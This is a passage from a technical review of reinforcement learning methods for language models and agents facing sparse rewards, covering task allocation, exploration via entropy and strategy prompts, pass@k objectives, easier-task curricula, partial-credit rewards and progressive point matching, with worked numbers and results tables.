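A method that chooses tasks from past results relies on data from an earlier version of the model. In the Knapsack RL runs, a pass through the 17,917 problems took 70 steps, so each estimate was about 70 steps old when the allocator used it. Reinforce-Ada's estimates give less weight to older results, which helps only if the model attempts the task again. For agents, the severity of this problem depends on the size of the task set. In Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run, every task came up at every step, so the estimates would have been up to date. Their software-repair run visited each task about three times, so an allocator that relies on each task's own history would have had no results to use until the second visit. Small groups of attempts also make the estimates noisy, because a few failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve a task.

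Rules that favour tasks of middling difficulty rarely select the hardest ones, even when the estimated success rates are right. If tasks are weighted by p(1−p), where p is the success rate, a task with a 50% success rate is about 250 times as likely to be chosen as one with a rate of 0.1%. The hard task then gets few attempts until training on other tasks makes it easier. This works only if the training set already contains suitable easier tasks, because none of these methods adds any. Some of the curricula in a later section do.

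No allocation can help much when the success rate is close to zero. If the hardest task in the three-task example received all 48 rollouts, it would have only a 4.7% chance of at least one success. After 1,000 steps of Knapsack RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model still failed every attempt at 3,596 of the training problems, compared with 3,793 under GRPO. It had solved 577 of those 3,596 at least once earlier in training but never solved the other 3,019, in a run that averaged 114 attempts per problem.

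## Making the model try different things

A model learns little from repeated attempts that all contain the same mistake, so another group of methods is designed to make the attempts differ. These methods can work only if the model can produce something better than what it usually writes. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally, while others argue that it also expands the range of tasks the model can solve.

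### Sharpening or expanding

The best-known evidence for sharpening is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and problems with images, before and after training. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models matched them as k reached the tens or hundreds, and then scored higher. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

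Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's. This only slightly narrowed the gap between the two models, so the trained model's lower entropy explains only part of it.

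Later work supports this view. Verma trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more distinct problems in 64 attempts. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared token choices in four pairs of base and trained models. The trained model preferred a different token at only 1 to 4% of positions, and that token was almost always among the base model's top five. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

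When Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's choices at those few positions, the base model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. This was guaranteed because both models always took their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's answer. Small changes per token also don't show that the base model could have sampled the whole solution. If a 1,000-token solution needs ten changes and the base model gives each new token a 30% chance, it will make all ten about once in 170,000 attempts, though it may have other ways to solve the problem.

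*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on earlier training. When models had already trained on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened them. When it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, pass@32 rose along with pass@1. This can't be the full explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had no such supervised stage and still lost coverage at large k.

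Training on a teacher's solutions also changes the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that ordinary training lowered average pass@256 across five models by 0.5 points, while a recipe that added a teacher's solutions to 20 problems per round raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can gain new abilities by imitating a stronger one.

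A more direct challenge comes from agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model had a slightly lower pass@1 than the base model (33.5% compared with 36.3%). With 64 attempts per question, it solved 81 questions and the base model solved 77. Its advantage grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. But the difference at 64 attempts comes from five questions that only the trained model solved and one that only the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur 11% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

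Pu and colleagues make a stronger claim for AppWorld. Their trained model solved 86.9% of tasks in a single run, while the base model solved 58.9% at least once in four runs. They conclude that training added ability that can't be obtained by resampling the base model.

Four attempts are too few to support this. If the base model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has an 81% chance of failing all four, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256. Yue and colleagues usually saw the base model catch up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so sharpening would also produce a large lead over best-of-4. In the earlier LOOP project, a different untrained model solved 87 of AppWorld's 90 training tasks with enough sampling. A much better test would be to run Pu and colleagues' base model 256 times on each of the 168 test tasks, which would take about 43,000 rollouts,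 a sixth of the number they used for training.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Success rates are seldom exactly zero, so "cannot solve" means "did not solve within a given number of attempts". Strictly speaking, a model that goes from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two has only been sharpened, but it has gained an ability that users would notice.

### More random tokens

The simplest way to vary attempts is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step. Suppose a solution depends on one unusual token with a probability of 0.1% and on 500 routine tokens, each with a probability of 99.9%. Assume that each position has only one alternative and that any mistake ruins the attempt. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 raises the unusual token's probability to 1%. But it also lowers each routine token's probability to 99%, so the chance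 of getting all 500 right falls from 61% to 0.7%. The overall success rate falls from 0.06% to 0.007%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the loss would usually be smaller.

An entropy bonus adds λH to the training objective, where H is the average entropy of the model's token probabilities and λ sets the strength of the bonus. Yang and colleagues say λ is hard to choose because a small bonus fails to stop entropy from collapsing and a large one makes the model too random. They also note that entropy is naturally higher where the model plans than where it carries out a plan, so a uniform bonus has much of its effect in the wrong places.

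One variant adds the bonus to each token's advantage instead:

A′ = A + min(αH, |A| / κ)

Here H is the entropy at that token, and α and κ are constants. The cap |A| / κ prevents the bonus from outweighing the reward. When every attempt in a group fails, A is zero, so the cap makes the bonus zero too. The method can therefore encourage variety only on tasks where some attempts already succeed.

DAPO's wider upper clipping limit is meant to help the probabilities of rare tokens grow faster. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch, instead of 0.012 under the usual limit. If every batch contained a success with this token, its probability would take at least 16 batches to reach 50%, instead of 22. The wider limit speeds up learning from a rare success, but it doesn't help the model reach its first success.

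When Qu and colleagues tried an entropy bonus on problems their model had failed 128 times, it only made entropy explode. Widening the clipping limit on the same problems also raised entropy without making noticeably more of them solvable, and the results were very sensitive to the exact limit.

They attribute the rise in entropy under wider clipping to how the model learns from a rare success. A single update takes probability away from the tokens the model used to favour, but it is too small to make the model reproduce the successful solution. The model's next attempts are therefore more random, and the effect builds up over many updates.

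Wider clipping helped DAPO on ordinary mathematics problems and kept entropy steadier in the RAFT++ experiments. Successes were common enough there for repeated updates to complete the change the first one began. But the benefit doesn't seem general. A group at Apple, whose work on agents is discussed below, found wider clipping harmful in all four of their environments and left it out.

### Rewarding pass@k

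Another approach rewards the model for solving a task at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the objective for one task is 1 − (1−p)^k, and its slope with respect to p is k(1−p)^(k−1). This slope is small when the model already solves the task often, so training does less to raise success rates that are already high.

The effect is easiest to see in the simplified setting behind Knapsack RL, a choice among fixed responses, where raising the correct response's score increases p in proportion to p(1−p). Multiplying this by the slope gives the strength of the push towards the correct response:

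| Success rate p | Ordinary objective | Pass@8 objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pass@8 objective shifts training effort from tasks the model solves half the time to tasks it solves 5% of the time. A pass@k objective has no effect on tasks the model has no chance of solving, whatever the value of k, because all the attempts fail and receive identical rewards.

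The method also has to score individual attempts. One simple way is to take all the sets of k attempts that include a given attempt and use the fraction of those sets that contain a success as its score. In a group of eight with one success, the success scores 1 for any k. With k = 4, each failure scores 3/7, because each of its sets includes three of the other seven attempts, and only one of those seven succeeded. The gap between success and failure is then 0.57, down from 1 when k = 1. With k = 8 the gap disappears, since all the attempts belong to the same successful set. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, would restore the gap at k = 4, but the version that Qu and colleagues describe omits this step.

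When trained on pass@k objectives with the same hard problems, the model solved fewer of them and earned less average reward than with the ordinary objective. Larger values of k made both results worse. The paper attributes this to the smaller gap, which weakens the signal from the few successes that occur. Pass@k objectives may still be useful on easier problems, where they can stop the model from settling on a single solution.

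### Different words, same action

All these methods change the probabilities of individual tokens, but differences in tokens are a poor measure of how much an agent's attempts vary. An agent can rename its variables and reword its comments but still call the same API with the same arguments, so the environment receives identical requests. Changing one token in an API's name can have a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that most exploration methods for language models work at the level of tokens, so a model can produce many versions of the same approach.

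*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone. The agent has to create a text file in a note-taking app that suggests the wrong file extension. It can change the extension only by opening a small drop-down menu. In 16 ordinary samples, the agent tapped slightly different points on the extension field and never opened the menu. A higher temperature would mainly scatter these taps further, and some might miss the intended button.

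### Exploring plans

Szot and colleagues, who work at Apple, published strategy-guided exploration (SGE) in March 2026. It varies the agent's plan and keeps the execution fairly stable. The method changes how GRPO samples attempts:

1. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy that describes what to do next.
2. It samples the strategy at a high temperature, usually 1.2, and everything after it at a lower one, usually 0.7.
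3. In about a quarter of cases, the prompt includes a strategy that failed on the same task earlier in training, and asks for a different or better one. For programming tasks, it also includes error messages and failed tests.
4. In some of the other cases, the prompt includes a strategy that succeeded.

In the phone example, this led the agent to tap several different parts of the dialogue box, including the drop-down menu.

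The strongest results come from 606 hard programming problems, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct could run its code and revise it. The untrained model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. SGE reached a success rate of 73% per attempt, compared with 64% for the best competing method. The SGE-trained model must therefore have solved at least 24 problems that the base model had failed 2,048 times. This is much better evidence of expansion than a comparison with best-of-4.

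But the base model's 2,048 attempts were independent, whereas SGE showed the model its earlier failures and the test results. Some of the new solutions may come from this extra information rather than from variety. The ablations suggest that both matter. On a harder subset of the problems, using only the high temperature or only the low one did worse than mixing the two. Removing the failed strategies also hurt performance, more than removing the successful ones did.

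SGE also improved results on new tasks in all four environments. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs:

| Environment | Untrained | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| AndroidWorld | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household robot simulation | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| AppWorld, easy tasks only | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

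The GRPO runs used the same strategy prompt, so SGE's gains over them come from the mixed temperatures and the reflection on earlier attempts. The AppWorld comparison probably overstates the need for SGE. Its GRPO baseline used groups of eight and 36 training tasks, and barely improved the 8-billion-parameter model. Pu and colleagues reached 79.5% on tasks of all difficulties with a 14-billion-parameter model, groups of 32 and no special exploration method. The models and training sets differ, but ordinary sampling can achieve more on AppWorld than it did in this baseline. No one has yet compared SGE with larger groups at the same sampling compute.

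Writing a strategy before every action also makes the agent slower, and past strategies take up space in the prompt. Attempts in these environments last only tens of steps. For longer tasks, Szot and colleagues suggest summarising the past strategies.

### Entropy across turns

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EPO*, gave early turns a larger entropy bonus than later ones, to encourage more variety while the agent chooses an approach. The entropy of early and late turns hardly changed relative to a uniform bonus. They attribute this to the model using the same parameters for every turn, so that encouraging variety in some turns also affects the others.

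Their method, entropy-regularized policy optimization (EPO), tries instead to keep entropy steady over the whole run. It minimises

policy loss − λ(H − βS)

where H is the average entropy over all turns of all attempts. S is a penalty for tokens whose entropy falls outside a band around the average from previous training steps. If the average so far is 1.0 and the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, a token with an entropy of 1.5 adds 0.3 to the penalty before weighting. The coefficient β starts at 2 and declines towards 1 during training.

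The table shows average success rates on tasks similar to those in training:

| Benchmark and model | PPO | PPO + EPO | GRPO | GRPO + EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4% | 96.8% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-3B | 72.3% | 73.4% | 63.3% | 75.8% |

The advertised 152% improvement comes from the jump from 38.4% to 96.8%. Without EPO, PPO's entropy fluctuated wildly in that setting and its reward stagnated, while GRPO did far better. EPO therefore seems most useful when training is unstable. Its bonus still affects training when every attempt fails, but it doesn't favor the kinds of variety that would lead to a success. The entropy band is also a crude target, because many tokens in a line of code should be almost certain.

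### Rewards for novelty

Novelty bonuses, also called curiosity bonuses, reward the agent for doing something unfamiliar. One version, random network distillation, uses two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction error is small for inputs the second network has often seen and larger for new ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

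Unlike a pass@k objective, this bonus gives different rewards to different failures, so a group with no successes can still change the model. But the change favours whatever is unfamiliar, which may include nonsense. Szot and colleagues tested it on their programming problems, giving the bonus only to failed attempts. Entropy rose, but the agent did worse than with ordinary GRPO. The entropy-based advantage described earlier did not raise pass@k above the base model's highest value.

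Measuring novelty by what the agent finds seems more promising than measuring it by words, but it clearly didn't help much when Zhai and colleagues tried it. They gave a bonus of 0.1 when an attempt retrieved a set of pages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. On the 100 two-step questions, the agent with the bonus got four right that the base model had got wrong, and got three wrong that the base model had got right. Without the bonus, it gained five and lost one. These numbers are too small to show that the bonus did harm.

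The task left little for such a bonus to improve. Each question came with only ten paragraphs to search, two of which contained the answer. Zhai and colleagues concluded that training had mainly improved how the agent reasoned about the information it found, whereas the bonus rewarded finding different information. The bonus might help more when an agent must discover an unfamiliar API or search the open web. Yang and colleagues found no study that compares the main novelty methods on a common benchmark, so choosing between them is largely guesswork.

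### Which tasks benefit from variety

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers a useful way to decide where variety is worth encouraging. Zhou sorts problems by the base model's success rate:

- **Above 60%:** the usual answer is already right, so sharpening does little harm.
- **10 to 60%:** ordinary groups contain enough successes to learn from.
- **About 0.2 to 10%:** correct solutions exist, but training can lose them.
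- **Below about 0.2%:** even 256 attempts will probably produce no success.

Zhou expects most of the loss in pass@k to occur in the third range. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight samples contains no success 92% of the time. Those groups don't directly reinforce the wrong answer, but training on other problems still changes the model. If that training makes the rare solution even rarer before any group samples it, the model may never learn it.

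Zhou's remedy protects these problems individually. The base model attempts each problem eight times, and if all eight attempts fail, training replaces the GRPO loss for that problem with a KL penalty that holds the model close to its original behaviour. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over GRPO across three training runs. However, the model can't learn from a success on a protected problem. A problem with a 5% success rate would fail the initial check 66% of the time, although Zhou repeats the check every 100 steps. Larger groups would be better for such problems if the developer has enough compute.

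At success rates below 0.2%, the experiments give mixed results. Extra randomness did not help with problems that Qu and colleagues' model had failed 128 times. SGE did help Qwen3-4B with programming problems it had failed 256 times, but there the model could learn from test results and its own failed strategies. The same method barely helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which solved almost none of the problems with or without it. Varying the plans therefore seems to require a model that can already come up with sensible alternatives. On the hardest tasks, the model probably also needs some feedback about why earlier plans failed.

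## Easier tasks and credit for partial progress

Developers can make rewards less rare without sampling more by adding easier tasks that the model can solve, or by scoring some failures higher than others. The model may carry over skills from the easier tasks to the hard one. Both approaches can produce a training signal when every attempt at the hard task fails, but that signal may teach the model the wrong thing.

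### The star-graph experiment

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested both approaches on a path-finding puzzle. The model gets a list of connections in a star graph, where several branches spread out from a central node, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one particular branch. The hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches of ten nodes each, so a model that copied a random branch without errors would be right one time in ten. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded, so it probably couldn't follow a branch reliably.

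They trained it with four methods:

- **Dr. GRPO** is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.
- **VinePPO** scores each step of the reasoning by how much it changes the model's chance of success.
- **Progress rewards** do the same with a different model's chance of success, and add the result to the outcome reward.
- **Best-of-N-aware training** rewards at least one success in N attempts, much like the pass@k objectives in the previous section.

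All four methods stayed at zero successes. VinePPO and progress rewards made each iteration about five times slower, so Prakash and Buvanesh ran them for about five times as long, still without success. They had to write their own code for several of the methods, but all four learned an easy version of the task with three branches of three nodes, which the untrained model already solved about 20% of the time. Faulty code is therefore unlikely to explain every failure.

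They then went back to Dr. GRPO and mixed easier graphs into the training set in equal proportions:

| Added to the hard graphs | Learned the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No |
| All three kinds | Yes |

With the two-branch graphs, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. With the two-node branches, it learned to look the answer up in the list and never needed to follow a path or backtrack. In both runs the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the data.

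Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every easier version of a task that is available, which saves the developer from guessing the right difficulty. The evidence for this is limited because the full mixture included the five-by-five graphs, which were enough on their own. The experiment therefore shows only that the other graphs did no harm. In a blog post about the work, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) also note that they haven't tried other types of task.

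### Why step rewards can vanish too

VinePPO calculates its step rewards as follows:

1. Split a rollout into steps.
2. From the end of each step, let the model finish the solution several times. The share of these continuations that succeed is the value of that point.
3. Give each step an advantage equal to the value after it minus the value before it.

*VinePPO* (2024) introduced a method that scores each step by sampling continuations from before and after it and comparing how often they succeed. If one of three continuations from before the step succeeds and two of three from after it do, the step gets an advantage of +0.33. The method replaces PPO's second network, whose value predictions were biased. It works because a model can continue from any partial answer, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. For an agent, the system would also have to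 restore the apps or files to their state at that step.

When no continuation succeeds, every value is zero, and so is every difference between values. Step rewards based on these differences help the model learn more from its successes, but it still needs a first success. Restarting from a good intermediate point may raise the chance of success, but if that chance is still only 1%, three continuations from that point will all fail about 97% of the time.

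Progress rewards can avoid this problem by using a stronger model, called a prover, to finish the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave non-zero step rewards about 50% and 60% of the time, but the model in training still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too different from the model. Another possible cause is that a prover that can solve a graph from the beginning doesn't need the weaker model's steps, so filler could score as well as real progress.

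Best-of-N-aware training failed for a different reason. Its weights become very large when almost every attempt fails, and pushing the model so strongly away from those failures also made it repeat itself. A stronger KL penalty prevented the repetition but didn't lead to any successes. The method failed even on the five-by-five graphs, which ordinary training with Dr. GRPO could learn.

### When easy problems slow down hard ones

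Qu and colleagues got the opposite result from adding easy tasks in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed 128 times in a row, with or without easy problems that it solved about 30% of the time:

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
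| 256 hard + 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

The easy problems improved the exam score but slowed progress on the hard set. Problems the model already solved about 60% of the time helped even less than those it solved 30% of the time.

Part of the drop may come from fewer attempts at the hard problems. If every run had the same batch size and number of steps, hard problems received half of the attempts with 256 easy problems in the mixture and only a fifth with 1,000. Pass@16 was no lower with 1,000 easy problems than with 256, so the extra easy problems mainly made the model less reliable on the hard problems it could sometimes solve.

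### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to ray interference, an effect that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues identified in reinforcement learning generally in *Ray Interference* (2019). It occurs when tasks both share parameters so that improving at one makes the model worse at another, and are learned slowly when the model rarely solves them, because it generates its own training data.

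Their smallest example has two tasks and two possible actions. Each task has a different correct action, but a shared parameter makes the same action more likely in both. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates, then under the average policy gradient J₁ changes at the rate

2[J₁(1−J₁)]² − J₁(1−J₁) · J₂(1−J₂)

and J₂ follows the same formula with the two swapped. The first term is what the task learns from its own rewards, and the second is the interference from the other task.

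Suppose J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.05. The easy task then improves at a rate of 0.113, while the hard task gets worse at a rate of 0.007. If J₂ stayed at 0.05, it would start to improve only once J₁ passed 0.89. But J₂ keeps falling in the meantime, and at J₂ = 0.01 the hard task learns from its own rewards 23 times more slowly than at 0.05. Overall performance therefore rises quickly, stalls for a long time, and then rises again.

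The long plateaus disappeared when each task had its own parameters. They also disappeared with supervised training, where the model sees the right action even if it would rarely choose it. With eight tasks instead of two, the model went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

To look for this effect in a language model, Qu and colleagues trained on two mathematics problems, one hard and one easy. The easy problem was either very similar to the hard one or very different from it, as measured by the model's internal representations of the text. Before this training, the model solved the two candidate easy problems about equally often. When the easy problem was very different, the model mastered it quickly but took much longer to learn the hard problem than when it trained on the hard problem alone.

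According to the paper's main text, adding the related problem slightly sped up learning on the hard problem, but according to a figure caption, learning took many more steps than with the hard problem alone. The experiment also covers very few problems, and when successes are this rare, the time until the first success depends heavily on luck. The experiment supports the idea that unrelated problems can interfere with learning, but it doesn't establish how much related ones help.

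### Whether the easy task teaches the right skill

The two sets of results are compatible if the benefit of an easy task depends on whether it teaches the skill that the hard task needs. The star-graph provers provide good evidence for this. The weaker one, trained only on five-by-five graphs, solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs. Provers follow branches and backtrack the same way at both sizes, so the larger graphs require little new skill. By contrast, a competition geometry problem may require an idea that practice on easy algebra would never teach.

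The baselines also differ. Training on hard graphs alone achieved nothing, so adding easier graphs couldn't have made the result worse, but training on hard mathematics problems alone raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%, a gain that adding easy problems could reduce.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of easier tasks in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They created a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the target tasks, the program had to accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these in 128 attempts.

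The model first trained on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate sets of similar difficulty. One set involved matching patterns of colours, and the other reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. The model mastered the target tasks almost completely after training on the pattern puzzles, but levelled off at a low success rate after the number puzzles. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to which easier tasks will help.

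This means that building a graded series of easier tasks takes a lot of work. Two numbers control the difficulty of a star graph, and a program can generate as many graphs as needed. An AppWorld task or a real software bug has no such settings. A developer would have to write easier versions, check that they can be solved, and then train on them to find out whether they teach the right skill. Sun and colleagues point out that suitable related tasks don't always exist.

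### Rewarding the share of tests passed

For programs and many agent tasks, the simplest form of partial credit is the share of tests passed:

reward = tests passed / total tests

LOOP and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both used this reward on AppWorld. The latter gave partial credit during training but counted only complete successes in evaluation.

GRPO can greatly exaggerate small differences in this reward. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but one passes three of four tests and the others pass two. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the best attempt an advantage of +2.65 and the rest −0.38, the same values as if the best attempt had been the only success. The leave-one-out method preserves the size of the difference, so the best attempt gets only +0.25.

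Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for the share of tests its programs passed on the same colour-sequence puzzles. The model stopped improving after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test. After they switched to a pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that partial credit can make an apparently unsolvable task learnable. However, the method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little but no program passed them all.

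Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found no such benefit on a broad mix of programming problems. They trained three models with groups of 16 and made exactly one update per batch. Each cell shows the result with pass-or-fail rewards, then with partial credit:

| Model and method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, GRPO | 40.6% / 40.9% | 57.6% / 55.6% |
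| R1-Distill-7B, leave-one-out | 41.0% / 40.8% | 58.8% / 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% / 44.2% | 59.1% / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% / 22.8% | 30.5% / 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning with GRPO on the first model, but much less with the leave-one-out method. This difference fits the exaggeration described above. The advantage disappeared by the end of training. The two GRPO runs on the first model also ended up solving almost the same training problems. Of 3,521 problems, 52 were solved only with pass-or-fail rewards and 45 only with partial credit.

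Starting with partial credit and switching to pass-or-fail rewards after a third of the run made little difference either. This is consistent with the Manufactoria result. The model could already solve many of the programming problems, so training never depended on partial credit. The Manufactoria puzzles were also variations on a single idea, and a partial solution to one could help with all the others.

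Pu and colleagues likewise saw no gain from partial credit on AppWorld, where groups of 32 attempts soon included complete successes. The size of the base model may also matter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that smaller ones needed rewards that changed in stages, while larger ones learned well from a simpler form of partial credit.

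### Partial credit in the wrong direction

A program that passes more tests isn't always closer to being correct. In an example from Li and colleagues, a program must compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells. One attempt used huge intermediate numbers and passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another used a better approach and needed only a minor fix, but it passed fewer tests. Partial credit therefore reinforced the first attempt and discouraged the second.

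To see how common this is, they took 392 problems for which every attempt in the group had failed. DeepSeek-R1 classified each failure as a near miss or a wrong approach by comparing it with a correct solution. Both kinds of failure occurred in 318 groups, and in 36.5% of these the best wrong approach passed more tests than the best near miss. In 57.4% of all 392 groups, partial credit reinforced at least one wrong approach and discouraged at least one near miss.

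The second figure makes partial credit look worse than it is. With 16 attempts per group, even a fairly accurate score would often get at least one of each kind wrong. The first figure means that the best near miss did at least as well as the best wrong approach in almost two thirds of cases. But a more direct test supports the criticism. Li and colleagues made a small update from each group and measured whether the correct solution became more likely. On average, its likelihood barely changed, because the effects of different attempts largely cancelled out.

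Agents can go wrong in similar ways. If one test checks that the agent paid nobody except the roommates, an agent that does nothing passes, while one that pays all the roommates and one stranger fails, even though it has learned most of the task.

### Critics and process rewards

PPO can also evaluate individual actions without extra rollouts. Its second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from a partial attempt, and an action gets credit if the predicted reward rises after it.

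Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well PPO's critics judge actions on ALFWorld and WebShop. They stopped the agent partway through a task, sampled several next actions, and let the agent finish the task several times after each one. They compared the critic's ranking of the actions with the results. The rankings were reasonably accurate near the end of a task but only slightly better than chance far from the end. Their accuracy also fluctuated during training.

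Critics are therefore least reliable for the early decisions in a long task, which are also the hardest to judge from the outcome. The test may exaggerate the problem because an early action often has little effect on the final result. A few rollouts then can't reliably show which of two actions is better, so even a perfect critic's ranking would differ from the measured one much of the time.

Their remedy, SCALE, trains the critic to also predict the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. An action gets extra credit if it raises this probability. SCALE gives the extra credit less weight when the predictions are poor, and none if they are no better than always guessing the average success rate. SCALE raised success rates by up to 4.1 points over the other methods tested. But a critic trained only on failures can learn only that success never happens, so SCALE doesn't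 solve the problem of getting a first success either.

With process rewards, a person or another model checks whether each step is correct. This gives the model a training signal even if every attempt fails, but a correct step may not bring it any closer to the answer. A model could collect rewards for a series of true but useless statements about a mathematics problem.

### Progressive point matching

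In September 2026, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, proposed rewarding progress towards a known solution. The method works as follows:

1. Take one reference solution for each task and list the intermediate results it reaches, ending with the final answer.
2. Let the model attempt the task in its own way, and split the attempt into segments.
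3. After each segment, count how many of the listed results the attempt has reached so far.
4. Reward each segment for the increase in that count.

An intermediate result also counts as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. If the reference solution proves two lemmas and then the answer, an attempt that finds the answer without either lemma gets all three points. Without this rule, an attempt that proved both lemmas and then failed would score higher than one that found the answer directly.

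Fu and colleagues prove that, if some policy can always reach the answer, the best policies under this reward are the same as under a pass-or-fail reward. The two rewards can still rank weaker policies differently. With ten points available, a policy that always earns nine but never reaches the answer averages 9, while one that solves the task 80% of the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 8. A pass-or-fail reward would rank the second policy higher.

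Another theorem shows how the training signal depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task has n intermediate results, and the model reaches each one with probability p once it has everything needed for it. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the average policy gradient with its random variation from one sample to the next. Because the noise falls with the square root of the number of rollouts, a ratio half as large requires four times as many rollouts. Leaving out constant factors, the theorem gives these results:

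| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio | Rollouts needed for n = 50 compared with n = 10, at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | p^(n/2) | 68 times as many |
| Share of results reached, one score per rollout | 1/√n | 5 times as many |
| Separate reward per turn, results build on each other | constant | the same |
| Separate reward per turn, independent results | √n | one fifth as many |

With a pass-or-fail reward, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. Partial credit slows this growth, and rewarding each turn separately can stop it, because a mistake no longer lowers the reward for the turns before it. The theorem behind these results makes assumptions similar to those of the simple model of long tasks in an earlier section, so it probably overstates the difficulty for agents that can recover from mistakes.

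Fu and colleagues describe a simulated task in which getting a single success with a pass-or-fail reward took more than 12 million samples. That is about 46 times as many rollouts as Pu and colleagues used in their entire AppWorld run. Simply rewarding every result in the reference solution made the agent copy a roundabout route, whereas with progressive point matching it could find the best one.

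The advantage on long tasks also appeared in experiments with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, a set of generated word problems whose length can be adjusted. The table shows success rates after equal amounts of training:

| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Process reward | 33% | 8% | 8% |
| Point matching, one score per rollout | 76% | 33% | 9% |
| Point matching, per segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

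Rewarding each segment worked slightly worse than a pass-or-fail reward on the shortest problems, but it doubled the success rate on the longest. The process reward did poorly at every length, which supports the view that correct steps are a weak measure of progress.

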